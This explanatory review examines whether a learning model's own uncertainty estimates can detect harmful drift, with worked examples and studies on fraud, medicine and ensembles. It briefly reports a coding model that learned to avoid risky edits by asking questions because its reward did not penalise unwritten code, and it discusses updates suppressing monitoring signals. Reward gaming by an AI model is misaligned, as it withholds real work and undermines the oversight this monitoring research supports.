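# Can a learning system's own uncertainty estimates be trusted to monitor its drift?

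## What would a model's uncertainty have to do to reveal drift?

In machine learning, drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, in the relation between its inputs and the correct answers, or in the system itself. Drift is harmful when it raises the error rate. The simplest way to detect harmful drift is to compare the system's answers with the correct ones, called labels, but in many deployments labels come late or cover only a few cases. Engineers therefore often use the system's own uncertainty about its answers, which they can compute without labels and which should rise when its errors rise. It is harder to tell whether uncertainty does rise with errors when the system keeps learning after release, because each update changes both the answers and the uncertainty.

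Card-fraud detection is an example. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a 2017 paper by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how such a system runs, based on the one their industrial partner used. A classifier gives every authorised payment a probability of being fraudulent. Investigators have time for only a few alerts a day; they contact the cardholders and record which alerts were real fraud. Every other payment stays unlabelled until a customer disputes it or enough time passes, such as a month, for the company to count it as genuine. At the end of each day the company retrains the classifier on the labels it has, and the new version scores the next day's payments. About 0.2% of the transactions in the paper's data were fraudulent.

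The fresh labels are few and skewed, because they come from the cards that the classifier ranked as riskiest. A new type of fraud that gets low scores triggers no alert, so no investigator looks at it, and evidence that the classifier is missing it arrives weeks later, if at all. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard, 2025) puts the delay at one to six months and calls it a "blind period".

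### When training and deployment merge

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how large language models are usually tested. Developers train a model, freeze its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), evaluate it and release it. The evaluation stays valid because users get the same model that the testers examined. That is no longer true if the weights change with every user's correction. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malware on the day of the test. Users who push back on refusals often have legitimate reasons, so a model that learns from their satisfaction learns to refuse less. After six months, the model differs from the one described in the test report, even though nobody has attacked it.

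That scenario is hypothetical, and according to the essay, learning of this kind is some way off in the most advanced models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that language models have stayed largely static because a network that learns new tasks tends to lose old ones. One commercial product has come close, though. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company Cursor adjusts its coding model, Composer, in response to users' reactions and can ship a new version every five hours. Each version has to pass a set of tests first. Even so, Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised code that it had not written. Cursor found this through its monitoring and changed the reward.

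The fraud company could retest each night's updated classifier on stored, labelled transactions to catch an update that had made it worse at detecting old fraud. But those transactions give no information about this week's fraud, which has no labels yet. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that freezing the model would not solve the problem either, because a fixed system in a changing world either degrades unsafely or needs people to step in. Updated and frozen models both need some check on live data that works without labels.

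### Four kinds of drift

The joint distribution of the inputs X and the correct answers Y factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y given X) · P(X) = P(X given Y) · P(Y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies changes in the data by which of these factors changes. This scheme doesn't cover changes caused by a model's own updates, because the data may not change at all. The medical examples below come from *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

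| Kind of drift | What changes | Example | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | P(X), while P(Y given X) holds | A hospital's patient population changes | Yes |
| Changed class frequencies (label shift) | P(Y), while P(X given Y) holds | Flu season | Partly |
| Changed relation (concept drift) | P(Y given X), while P(X) holds | New medical guidelines | No |
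| Changed model | The model, through its own updates | Composer's retreat from risky edits | Only if the update leaves the signal intact |

Any monitoring signal computed without labels, including a model's uncertainty, is a function of the input and the model. If the model and the distribution of inputs stay the same, so does the distribution of the signal, even if the correct answers change. Uncertainty therefore can't reveal this kind of concept drift. Solozobov (2026) observed this in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* after injecting artificial drift into a set of about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of label-free indicators detected changed inputs in every monitoring window but did not detect concept drift when the inputs were unchanged. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to cause such drift by making their payments look like everyone else's.

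That argument assumes a fixed model, so it fails for one that keeps learning. The signal can then change even when the world has not. Updates can also do damage. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) warns that any replacement may be worse than the previous model, overall or on one slice of the traffic, without anyone noticing. The old and new versions typically agree on 80% to 99.9% of cases, so all of the damage is in the remaining 0.1% to 20%. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies models that update on incoming unlabelled data while they make predictions. In the extreme case, called collapse, such a model gives the same answer to every input.

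Drift of any kind can be harmless. Dolin and colleagues therefore want two statistical tests, one for whether the data distribution has changed and one for whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The performance test needs labels, and the model's uncertainty is supposed to substitute for them.

### Entropy, disagreement and their relatives

A classifier's probability output is a list of numbers, one for each possible answer, that add up to one. The largest of them is the classifier's confidence. Predictive entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the answers:

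H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the answers c.

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately for the same task, often from different random starting weights, and whose predictions they average. Its members can differ, and the usual measure of ensemble disagreement is a mutual information, which Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, writes as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the M members:

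disagreement = H(average prediction) − (1/M) Σ H(prediction of member m).

In the standard interpretation, the average member entropy measures noise in the world, and the disagreement among members measures what the model has not learned. Young's paper disputes this interpretation but accepts the formula.

Suppose an ensemble has two members and there are two possible answers. If one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member's own entropy is 0.325, so the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and total entropy are the same, but each member's own entropy is also 0.693, so the disagreement is zero. A monitor that tracks only total entropy therefore cannot distinguish disagreement between confident members from uncertainty that they share.

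Training several networks takes a lot of computation, and MC dropout imitates this approach with less. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. MC dropout keeps doing so at prediction time, runs the same input through the network several times, and uses the spread of the results as the measure of uncertainty. Conformal prediction instead uses held-out labelled examples to choose a cutoff on the model's scores, then returns a set of answers that is larger when the model is less sure. The set contains the truth at a chosen rate, say 90%, provided the order of the observations carries no information.

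Calculating entropy or ensemble disagreement doesn't use the correct answer. Two ensemble members that both predict (0.99, 0.01) have an entropy of 0.056 and a disagreement of zero, whether they are always right or always wrong. Any link between these values and the models' errors must come from how the models learned, and further learning can break it.

### What the signal has to do

A useful signal has to give wrong predictions higher uncertainty scores than right ones. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. This probability is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When errors are rare, a signal with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 predictions are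 wrong. A signal with an AUROC of 0.9 might flag 90 of those errors along with 990 of the 9,900 correct predictions, which is eleven false alarms for every error caught.

Calibration is a stronger requirement. Of all the predictions a calibrated model makes with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Such a model would be easy to monitor without labels, because its average uncertainty, taken as one minus the top probability, would match its error rate. For example, 1,000 predictions with an average confidence of 0.93 would contain about 70 errors. Solozobov points out that tools that estimate performance this way are circular, because concept drift breaks the calibration they rely on, usually making the estimate too favourable. Schirmer and colleagues require only ranking, which is a much weaker condition.

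Ranking alone is not enough for an alarm, though. An alarm needs a threshold, and the threshold keeps its meaning only if the signal keeps its scale. Here are ten predictions from a model before and after an update, with an alarm threshold of 0.30 on uncertainty:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 8, each with uncertainty 0.10 | 6, each with uncertainty 0.02 |
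| Wrong predictions | 2, each with uncertainty 0.50 | 4, each with uncertainty 0.10 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average uncertainty | 0.18 | 0.052 |
| Predictions above 0.30 | 2 | 0 |

The error rate has doubled, from 20% to 40%. The ranking is still perfect, but average uncertainty has fallen by more than two thirds and the alarm no longer goes off. If the update had instead raised uncertainty to 0.35 for the correct predictions and 0.75 for the wrong ones, the AUROC would still be 1, but the alarm would flag every prediction.

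Something similar happens to real models even without an update. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) trained models on loans from 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016. The models ranked risky borrowers above safe ones about as well as before, though not very well (AUROC between 0.62 and 0.66). But the default rate in the data had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities were off by seven to eight percentage points on average. Some of the rise in defaults may come from how the dataset selects loans, which the study could not determine. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) found a more severe version of this problem across groups of chest X-rays. AUROC and average confidence were both highest in the quarter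 of cases where small changes to the image moved the prediction most, but the share of sick patients that the model caught at its fixed threshold was 0.25 to 0.30 lower there than in more stable groups.

When an update changes the scale of a model's scores, engineers can sometimes restore it. Security teams retrain their attack detectors continuously, and *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) proposes refitting, for every release, a map from raw scores to false-alarm rates on harmless traffic, so that "1% false alarms" keeps the same meaning. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests for such a change by updating a model while keeping its probe fixed (a probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations). It then measures how often harmless inputs cross a threshold that only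 1% of them crossed before the update. Comparing AUROC before and after can miss this change because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

No such map can restore a lost ranking. If an update makes the model as confident in its errors as in its correct answers, no confidence threshold can separate them. Updates must therefore also not change the signal independently of the errors. Suppose nightly retraining changes the predictions of both members of an ensemble from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.99, 0.01). Their entropy drops from 0.325 to 0.056, which is appropriate if their accuracy has risen to match. Otherwise the drop is signal suppression, meaning a fall in the monitoring signal caused by an update that did not reduce the errors the signal was meant to show. Some adaptation methods have lower entropy as their training objective.

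### False alarms and missed drift

A monitor can fail by raising an alarm when nothing harmful has happened or by missing harmful drift. False alarms cost money, since they can lead to retraining a model that still works. They also wear out the people who answer them, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that investigators may start to ignore alerts. When the monitor misses drift, the model's errors accumulate.

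*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) contains a clear case of missed drift in a model trained on January Telegram data and never updated. The monitor was the average of one minus the model's top probability. Until March it rose with the true error rate, from 0.212 to 0.247 as errors went from 13.4% to 27.5%. It then fell to 0.242 and stayed there while the error rate climbed to 34.6% in May. A second classifier, trained on Reddit data from 2019, had almost the same reading, 0.241, at an error rate of 15.3%.

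Limiting false alarms does not ensure that a monitor will detect drift. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot failures, uses a threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm during a successful run to at most 5%. The bound covers only runs under familiar conditions. The experimenters have to measure how many failures the alarm catches after a shift.

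The condition that Schirmer and colleagues place on an uncertainty signal has the same lopsidedness. For plain right-or-wrong errors it comes from simple bookkeeping. If a monitor flags every prediction above some threshold, then

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but correct + share wrong but unflagged.

On live data, one can measure only the share of predictions that the monitor flags. Schirmer and colleagues measure the share that are flagged but correct on labelled data before deployment, and assume that this share later rises by no more than the share of live predictions that are wrong but unflagged. Under this assumption, the live error rate is at least the live flagged share minus the original flagged-but-correct share. For example, if 10% of the labelled predictions were flagged but correct and the monitor now flags 40% of live predictions, at least 30% of live predictions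 are wrong, which warrants an alarm.

If an update shrinks every uncertainty until the monitor flags nothing, then the monitor flags no correct predictions, so the assumption holds, and the lower bound on the error rate is minus 10%. The model could be wrong every time without setting off the alarm. This is why Schirmer and colleagues recompute the threshold after each update. Their assumption held in nearly all of their experiments, where they had the labels to check it.

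## Does uncertainty reveal drift when the model is not being updated?

A frozen model gives the same input the same uncertainty every time, apart from deliberate randomness such as dropout. If its average uncertainty changes by more than chance would explain, the inputs must have changed. This makes a frozen model easier to monitor than a learning model, whose updates can also change its uncertainty.

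### From a score to an alarm

Most uncertainty-based detectors follow the same steps. The model makes a prediction for each incoming input, and a formula such as entropy turns the prediction into an uncertainty score. A change detector receives these scores in order and raises an alarm when their average shifts. Engineers obtain labels for recent inputs only after an alarm, then use them to retrain the model.

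The usual change detector is ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007. It keeps a window of recent scores. After each new score, it tries splitting the window into an older part with n₀ scores and a newer part with n₁ scores, and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN reports a change and discards the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. In the simplest version, for scores between 0 and 1, the threshold is

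√( ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) ), where n = n₀ + n₁.

ADWIN's sensitivity setting δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, whereas some newer tests limit it over the whole time a monitor runs. At a common default of δ = 0.002, the averages of two groups of 50 scores must differ by at least 0.49 to trigger an alarm. The required gap falls to 0.17 for two groups of 500 and 0.06 for two groups of 5,000. ADWIN therefore detects large jumps quickly but needs many predictions to detect small ones.

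### Two early detectors

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, track how many inputs fall near a classifier's decision boundary. Their method, margin density detection (MD3), typically counts an input as uncertain if the probabilities of the two classes differ by at most 0.5, so the top probability is at most 0.75. MD3 keeps a running average of the share of uncertain inputs. In the experiments, it flagged possible drift and requested a batch of labels when this share moved more than two standard deviations from its value on the training data. If accuracy had also dropped, MD3 retrained the model and calculated a new reference value; otherwise, it treated the alarm as false.

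On four streams of spam, phishing and network-attack data, MD3 used labels for only 5% to 19% of the examples. Its accuracy was on average within about 1.3 percentage points of that of a detector that used every label.

The alarm has to respond to both rises and falls in the share of uncertain inputs. In one artificial test, the error rate rose by 41 percentage points while the share of uncertain inputs fell by 72 points. In another, all the features shifted at once and the inputs landed far from the decision boundary. The error rate rose by 50 points, but the share of uncertain inputs fell by only 5 points for one type of classifier and did not change for the other. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such extreme shifts rare. When one happens, the labelling step can't help, because MD3 requests labels only after the share has moved.

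Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, used MC dropout instead, although other researchers dispute what the spread of dropout predictions measures. For classification, their detector runs each input through the network 50 times, averages the predictions and passes the entropy of the average to ADWIN. They compared it with a test for changes in the inputs. On two artificial streams with known change points, both methods found every harmful drift. The input test was two to five times faster but raised 17 false alarms on one stream and 11 on the other, while the dropout detector raised none. The dropout detector has the advantage of ignoring changes in features that have little effect on the predictions.

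Baier and colleagues also used ten real data streams whose true change points are unknown, so they measured how good the predictions were when each alarm led to retraining. On all ten, retraining at the alarms gave better predictions than retraining the same number of times at even intervals.

### Do better uncertainty estimates make better detectors?

*An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (Winter, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) combined five uncertainty estimation methods with the drift detector ADWIN and tested them on seven real data streams. One stream contains gas-sensor readings, one electricity prices, one webcam images of Venice, and four sensor recordings of flying insects. Each model was trained on the first 5% of a stream. After an alarm, the researchers retrained it on the original 5% plus the most recent 1%, with labels. They ran every experiment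 five times.

The simplest estimator was the entropy of an ordinary network's output. The others were MC dropout with 100 passes, an ensemble of three networks, SWAG, and ASH. SWAG fits a probability distribution to the weights a network passes through during training, then averages the predictions of 100 networks drawn from that distribution. ASH makes a single prediction after switching off 60% of the activations in a late layer. Winter and colleagues scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The averages below are calculated from their scores for each stream.

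| Estimator | Average MCC | Streams where it scored highest | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy | 0.423 | 1 | 6,821 s |
| MC dropout | 0.422 | 1 | 7,339 s |
| Ensemble | 0.417 | 1 | 15,653 s |
| SWAG | 0.426 | 2 | 9,036 s |
| ASH | 0.421 | 2 | 6,890 s |

The estimators that needed more computation were hardly better than plain entropy, if at all. The ensemble took more than twice as long and had the lowest average. SWAG's probabilities were much better calibrated than the others' on nearly every stream, but this made little difference to the results. A plausible reason is that ADWIN compares a signal only with its own past, so a model that is always overconfident by the same amount can still set off an alarm at the right time.

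It is less clear how much the alarms themselves contributed. Winter and colleagues repeated the SWAG experiment with the same number of retrainings at even intervals. Even spacing matched or beat the alarms on four of the seven streams. Averaged over all seven, the MCC was 0.293 with no retraining, 0.411 with evenly spaced retraining and 0.426 with alarms. Almost nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from retraining itself, and the rest from its timing. This result is weaker than that of Baier and colleagues, perhaps partly by chance, since the comparison covered only SWAG, which did much worse than the other four estimators on one of the insect streams.

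Both studies also set ADWIN's sensitivity parameter, δ, separately for each stream. In the seven-stream comparison, δ ranged from 0.1 to 10⁻²⁰. Someone monitoring a new system wouldn't know which value to choose without some earlier drift to tune it on.

### Calibration on shifted data

An alarm needs only a change in average uncertainty, but estimating the error rate from uncertainty also requires the probabilities to stay calibrated when the inputs shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether they do on images, text and online advertising data. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

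Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions got stronger. One common remedy, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out labelled data. It worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply under strong distortion. Ensembles performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or strong distortion, which suggests that the ensembles' advantage did not come only from their size.

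*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) closely reproduced the results for single networks, dropout and ensembles on one of the image datasets. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) replaced the artificial distortions with real shifts, such as new hospital scanners and different locations. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Ensembles again improved calibration, as did starting from a foundation model (a large network already trained on broad data), and combining the two worked best. However, improving calibration on shifted data often made it worse on familiar data.

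Other recent results show that the remaining problem can be large. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of satellite images under simulated cloud. For one model under heavy cloud, the calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. The scaling constant came from clear images, so it contained no information about clouds. Ensembles fixed only part of the problem. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) studied models that predict a number with an interval around it. On familiar data, the conformal methods' intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Under severe shift, that rate collapsed, and only methods that could decline to answer kept their target rate. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that calibration on familiar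 data is a weak predictor of behaviour under shift.

These failures do less damage to an alarm than to an estimate of the error rate. If a model's accuracy falls by 40 points and its confidence by 10, ADWIN can still detect the change, but anyone who estimates the error rate from the confidence will greatly underestimate the loss of accuracy.

### Confidence far from the training data

Sometimes confidence does not fall at all as inputs drift away from the training data. For example, a classifier with one input x and two classes, trained on inputs between −2 and 2, might give the first class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). Its confidence is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.98 at x = 2. At x = 10, far outside the training data, its confidence differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. This happens because the classifier's score depends only on which side of the boundary an input is on and how far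 away it is, not on whether the training data contained anything similar.

Many neural networks behave the same way because their layers compute weighted sums and then set negative values to zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. A straight line leading away from the training data eventually enters a last region and stays there. In that region, the gap between the scores of two classes usually grows in proportion to distance, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1 and the entropy approaches zero. Training doesn't prevent this because it adjusts the predictions only where there are data. An ensemble doesn't necessarily help either, because its members agree wherever their scores all grow in favour of the same class.

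Real images have bounded pixel values and can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, so we can't infer from this argument how confident a network will be on a particular unfamiliar image. Ovadia and colleagues measured this confidence by training networks on handwritten digits and then giving them images that were not digits. Most methods still produced confident predictions with very low entropy.

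DataEval's *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, the documentation for a software tool that compares entropies, warns that the tool may miss drift if the model stays confident while wrong. It also advises against using the training set as the reference for normal entropy. Models are usually more confident on their training data, so live data could look like drift even if it hasn't changed.

### Changed answers with unchanged inputs

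Better uncertainty estimates might fix misplaced confidence, but they can't detect a change in the correct answers when the inputs stay the same. Suppose a hospital uses a frozen model to decide who needs treatment. Of every 1,000 patients, 800 have a low test reading, and the model predicts "no treatment" for them with 95% confidence. The other 200 have a high reading, and it predicts "treatment" with 80% confidence. The model is calibrated, so it is wrong for 40 patients in each group. Its error rate is 8%, the same as its average uncertainty.

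New guidelines then recommend treatment for half of the patients with low readings. The same kinds of patients keep arriving, and the model gives them the same predictions with the same confidence. It is now wrong about 400 patients in the first group and still wrong about 40 in the second. The error rate has risen to 44%, but average uncertainty is still 8%. Entropy and ensemble disagreement haven't changed either.

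The same holds for any alarm rule that uses only a frozen model's scores. Those scores depend only on the inputs, so the chance of an alarm can't change unless the distribution of the inputs does. If only the correct answers change, a rule with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect the change 5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Adding randomness such as dropout doesn't help, because its effect doesn't depend on the answers either.

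When the inputs change as well, the same reasoning gives a limit on detection:

P(alarm after the change) − P(alarm before it) ≤ TV.

Here TV is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of batches, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of batches. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a bound of this type and tests it on a standard set of small photographs. Scores combined over 10,000 images detected image corruption with an AUROC of 0.955, but the AUROC was exactly 0.5 when only the labels changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) likewise found that none of its label-free measures moved when only the answers changed.

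This matters more the more often answers change while the inputs stay the same. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that drift affecting both inputs and answers is still detectable. Baier and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a change in the answers alone, but assume that in most real settings the inputs change too.

Sanderink's results on share prices are a reason for caution. Uncertainty scores for a model that ranks shares identified its bad days with an AUROC of only about 0.55. There were at most 100 shares and their prices tend to move together, so a lack of independent data may explain part of the low score. But a monitor that used early, partial returns reached 0.796. Those returns are incomplete labels, so they contain information about the answers that the uncertainty scores lack.

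### When drift is slow

Some systems receive a kind of label automatically. For example, a robot's world model is a network that predicts what the robot's sensors will read next, and the actual reading then shows how wrong the prediction was. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) used this prediction error to look for slow sensor drift in four simulated walking robots. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. After step 300, Hong added to the velocity readings an error that grew by a fixed amount ε at every step.

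The share of runs with an alarm jumped from almost none to almost all within a narrow range of ε. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, this threshold was between 0.0003 and 0.004, depending on the detector's settings. Larger world models made smaller prediction errors but had the same thresholds, because the detector measures errors relative to their normal variation, which also shrank. The exact thresholds probably also depend on the length of the runs, because an error that keeps growing would eventually become large enough to detect.

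Hong also tested an error that rose and fell in a regular wave, and no detector found it at any strength. Hong concludes that this kind of monitoring cannot detect periodic drift, but the comparison with steady drift is uneven because, at ε = 0.01, the steady error reaches 7 by the end of a run while the wave never exceeds 0.01. The best evidence for the conclusion comes from the strongest waves, which reached 0.5 and still went undetected. For HalfCheetah, steady drift near the lowest threshold ended at only about 0.2, and the most sensitive settings detected it.

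Drift can also cause a failure before the detector has enough data. Hopper, a one-legged robot, fell in about half of the runs even with almost no drift. At ε = 0.05, it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began. The detectors needed about 50 steps of data, so none raised an alarm.

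## What does training do to ensemble disagreement?

The members of an ensemble start from different random weights, and training adjusts each of them to fit the labels. Where labelled examples are plentiful, the members should make similar predictions because the labels constrain them all. Where examples are scarce or absent, each member's prediction depends on how it generalises, so the members should differ. If both expectations hold, disagreement rises when inputs drift away from the training data and falls once the ensemble has learned from the new data.

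Disagreement within an ensemble is meant to measure its ignorance, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that training can remove all disagreement while the ignorance remains, or leave an amount of disagreement that depends on how engineers chose the starting weights.

### A question the data cannot answer

Young's main example has inputs from two regions, here called A and B. Labels in region A are fair coin flips. Labels in region B depend on a hidden bit J, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A label in B is 1 with probability 0.9 if J is 1, and with probability 0.1 if J is 0. A model sees labels only from A and has to predict one from B. No number of labels from A gives information about J, but a few from B would reveal it.

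The best available prediction gives both answers a probability of 0.5. The true ignorance about J is the entropy of that prediction minus the entropy that would remain for someone who knew J, which is 0.368 nats. In an ensemble that represented this ignorance faithfully, half the members would predict 0.9 and half 0.1, as in the earlier two-member example, so their disagreement would also be 0.368 nats.

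### When every member learns the same hedge

Ordinary training doesn't produce such an ensemble. Suppose a network is trained on many problems of this kind, each with its own J, and receives the correct region B label after each prediction. It can't distinguish the problems, and the label is 1 in half of the cases overall. The usual training objective is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. Always predicting 0.9 gives an average loss of 1.204, while always predicting 0.5 gives 0.693. Training therefore pushes every member towards 0.5, and the disagreement disappears.

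Young's Theorem 5 generalises this under three assumptions:

- The networks can express the best prediction, and no other prediction has an equally low expected loss.
- With enough training, every member gets arbitrarily close to that prediction, whatever its random seed.
- The disagreement measure is bounded, changes continuously with the predictions and is zero when all members agree. The usual mutual information meets these conditions.

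Expected disagreement then goes to zero for an ensemble of any size. The true ignorance stays the same because it depends on the problem, not on the training.

To test this, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks, each with 12 inputs and 32 hidden units. Each network received 12 coin flips from region A, predicted a label from region B and learned from the correct label. Every batch contained 256 new problems. Average disagreement across ten repeats fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368. Even the early disagreement was unrelated to J, since it came from the random starting weights.

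The shared prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and its entropy correctly indicates a guess. But the ensemble's outputs no longer distinguish ignorance from noise, so neither entropy nor disagreement would change if live inputs moved from region A to region B. The ensemble would not be missing a harmful drift, because the error rate is 50% in both regions. But engineers would have no sign that buying labels from region B could cut the error rate there to 10%.

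### When the starting weights set the spread

The collapse requires labels for the kind of input in question. An ordinary deep ensemble trains on one dataset and has no labels for unfamiliar inputs, and many functions fit its data equally well. Young's Theorem 6 covers this situation for linear models with more weights than training examples. The starting weights are independent random numbers with standard deviation α, and gradient descent runs until the model fits noiseless labels exactly.

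A model with two weights and one training example is enough to see what happens. The example has the input (1, 0) and the label 3. Training moves the first weight to 3 in every member but never touches the second, because the second input is zero. All members therefore predict 3 for the input (1, 0). For (1, 2) they predict 3 plus twice their second starting weight, so their predictions have a variance of 4α². In general,

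variance of the predictions at x = α² ‖Px‖²,

where P removes the part of x that lies in directions covered by the training inputs. If the true weights vary with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ² ‖Px‖². The ensemble is therefore off by a factor of (α/τ)². With τ = 1 and α = 0.1, it understates the variance a hundredfold. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples. It matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%, and the ensembles gave the correct variance only when α happened to equal τ.

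This result is less of a problem for monitoring than the collapse. The ensemble members still agree exactly on the training data, and they disagree more the further an input lies outside the directions those data cover. If the true weights are equally uncertain in every direction, ranking inputs by disagreement gives exactly the right order, and only the scale of the disagreement is arbitrary. Engineers who use a fixed alarm threshold would have to recalibrate it whenever α changes.

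Young expects practical ensembles to fall between the two cases. An ensemble that keeps learning may contain both. In card-fraud detection, for instance, training on common payments with plenty of confirmed labels moves the members towards the same predictions. Unusual payments that nobody investigates have no confirmed labels to train on, so the members' differences there come largely from their starting weights.

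The linear model also makes it possible to work out what happens when the correct answers change and training continues. Suppose two members with weights a and b take a step of size η on the same inputs X and labels y. The weights a become a − ηXᵀ(Xa − y), and b changes by the same rule, so their difference becomes

(I − ηXᵀX)(a − b).

The labels cancel out of the formula for disagreement. If the correct answer for the input (1, 0) changes from 3 to 5, every member starts at 3 and they all move to 5 together. They are all wrong until they reach 5, but their disagreement stays at zero. Deep classifiers do not follow this formula exactly, and their members often see the data in different orders, but there is no general reason for relearning to make an ensemble disagree.

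Comparing the members' weights instead of their predictions wouldn't help. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that the weights can remain uncertain even when unlimited data have determined the function a network computes. One reason is that reordering a network's hidden units rearranges its weights without changing its predictions.

### Larger models and more data

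Disagreement also depends on the size of the members. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with a simple case in which each member is a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. Suppose there are two groups, each with one network that predicts 0.9 and one that predicts 0.1. Both averages are 0.5, so the groups agree perfectly, although the disagreement among the four networks is 0.368. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups of one to twelve. Larger groups disagreed less about unfamiliar kinds of images, and their disagreement was somewhat worse at separating those images from familiar ones.

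Kirsch suggests that a wide network resembles an ensemble, because each layer adds up the contributions of many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. In a test on handwritten digits, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks at several widths. As width increased, accuracy stayed about the same, but disagreement fell, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing. Signal suppression would occur if an engineer switched to wider networks and kept the old alarm threshold, because the same number of errors would trigger fewer alarms.

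The ranking held in this test, and disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better than before. Kirsch notes that earlier work by Fellaji and Pennerath found a marked deterioration in networks trained on small colour photographs. Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network by switching off different sets of weights, and they disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. Kirsch acknowledges that this is consistent with a hidden ensemble but does not prove that one exists.

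Kirsch's link to the theory of infinitely wide networks is less convincing. Kirsch says that all such networks reach the same function regardless of their starting weights. But *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) derives a formula for very wide networks in which the initial function remains part of the trained prediction, so random starting weights can still cause disagreement, as they do in Young's linear model.

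In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) tested the common expectations that disagreement falls as the training set grows and is higher for larger models, which can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks on three image datasets, varying the network size and using between 0.5% and 100% of the training data. Larger models nearly always disagreed less, the opposite of what theory predicts. More data usually reduced disagreement on digits and house numbers, but on small photographs only 42% of the increases in training set size did so. An ensemble that retrains on a growing dataset could therefore show rising disagreement even when nothing in the world has changed.

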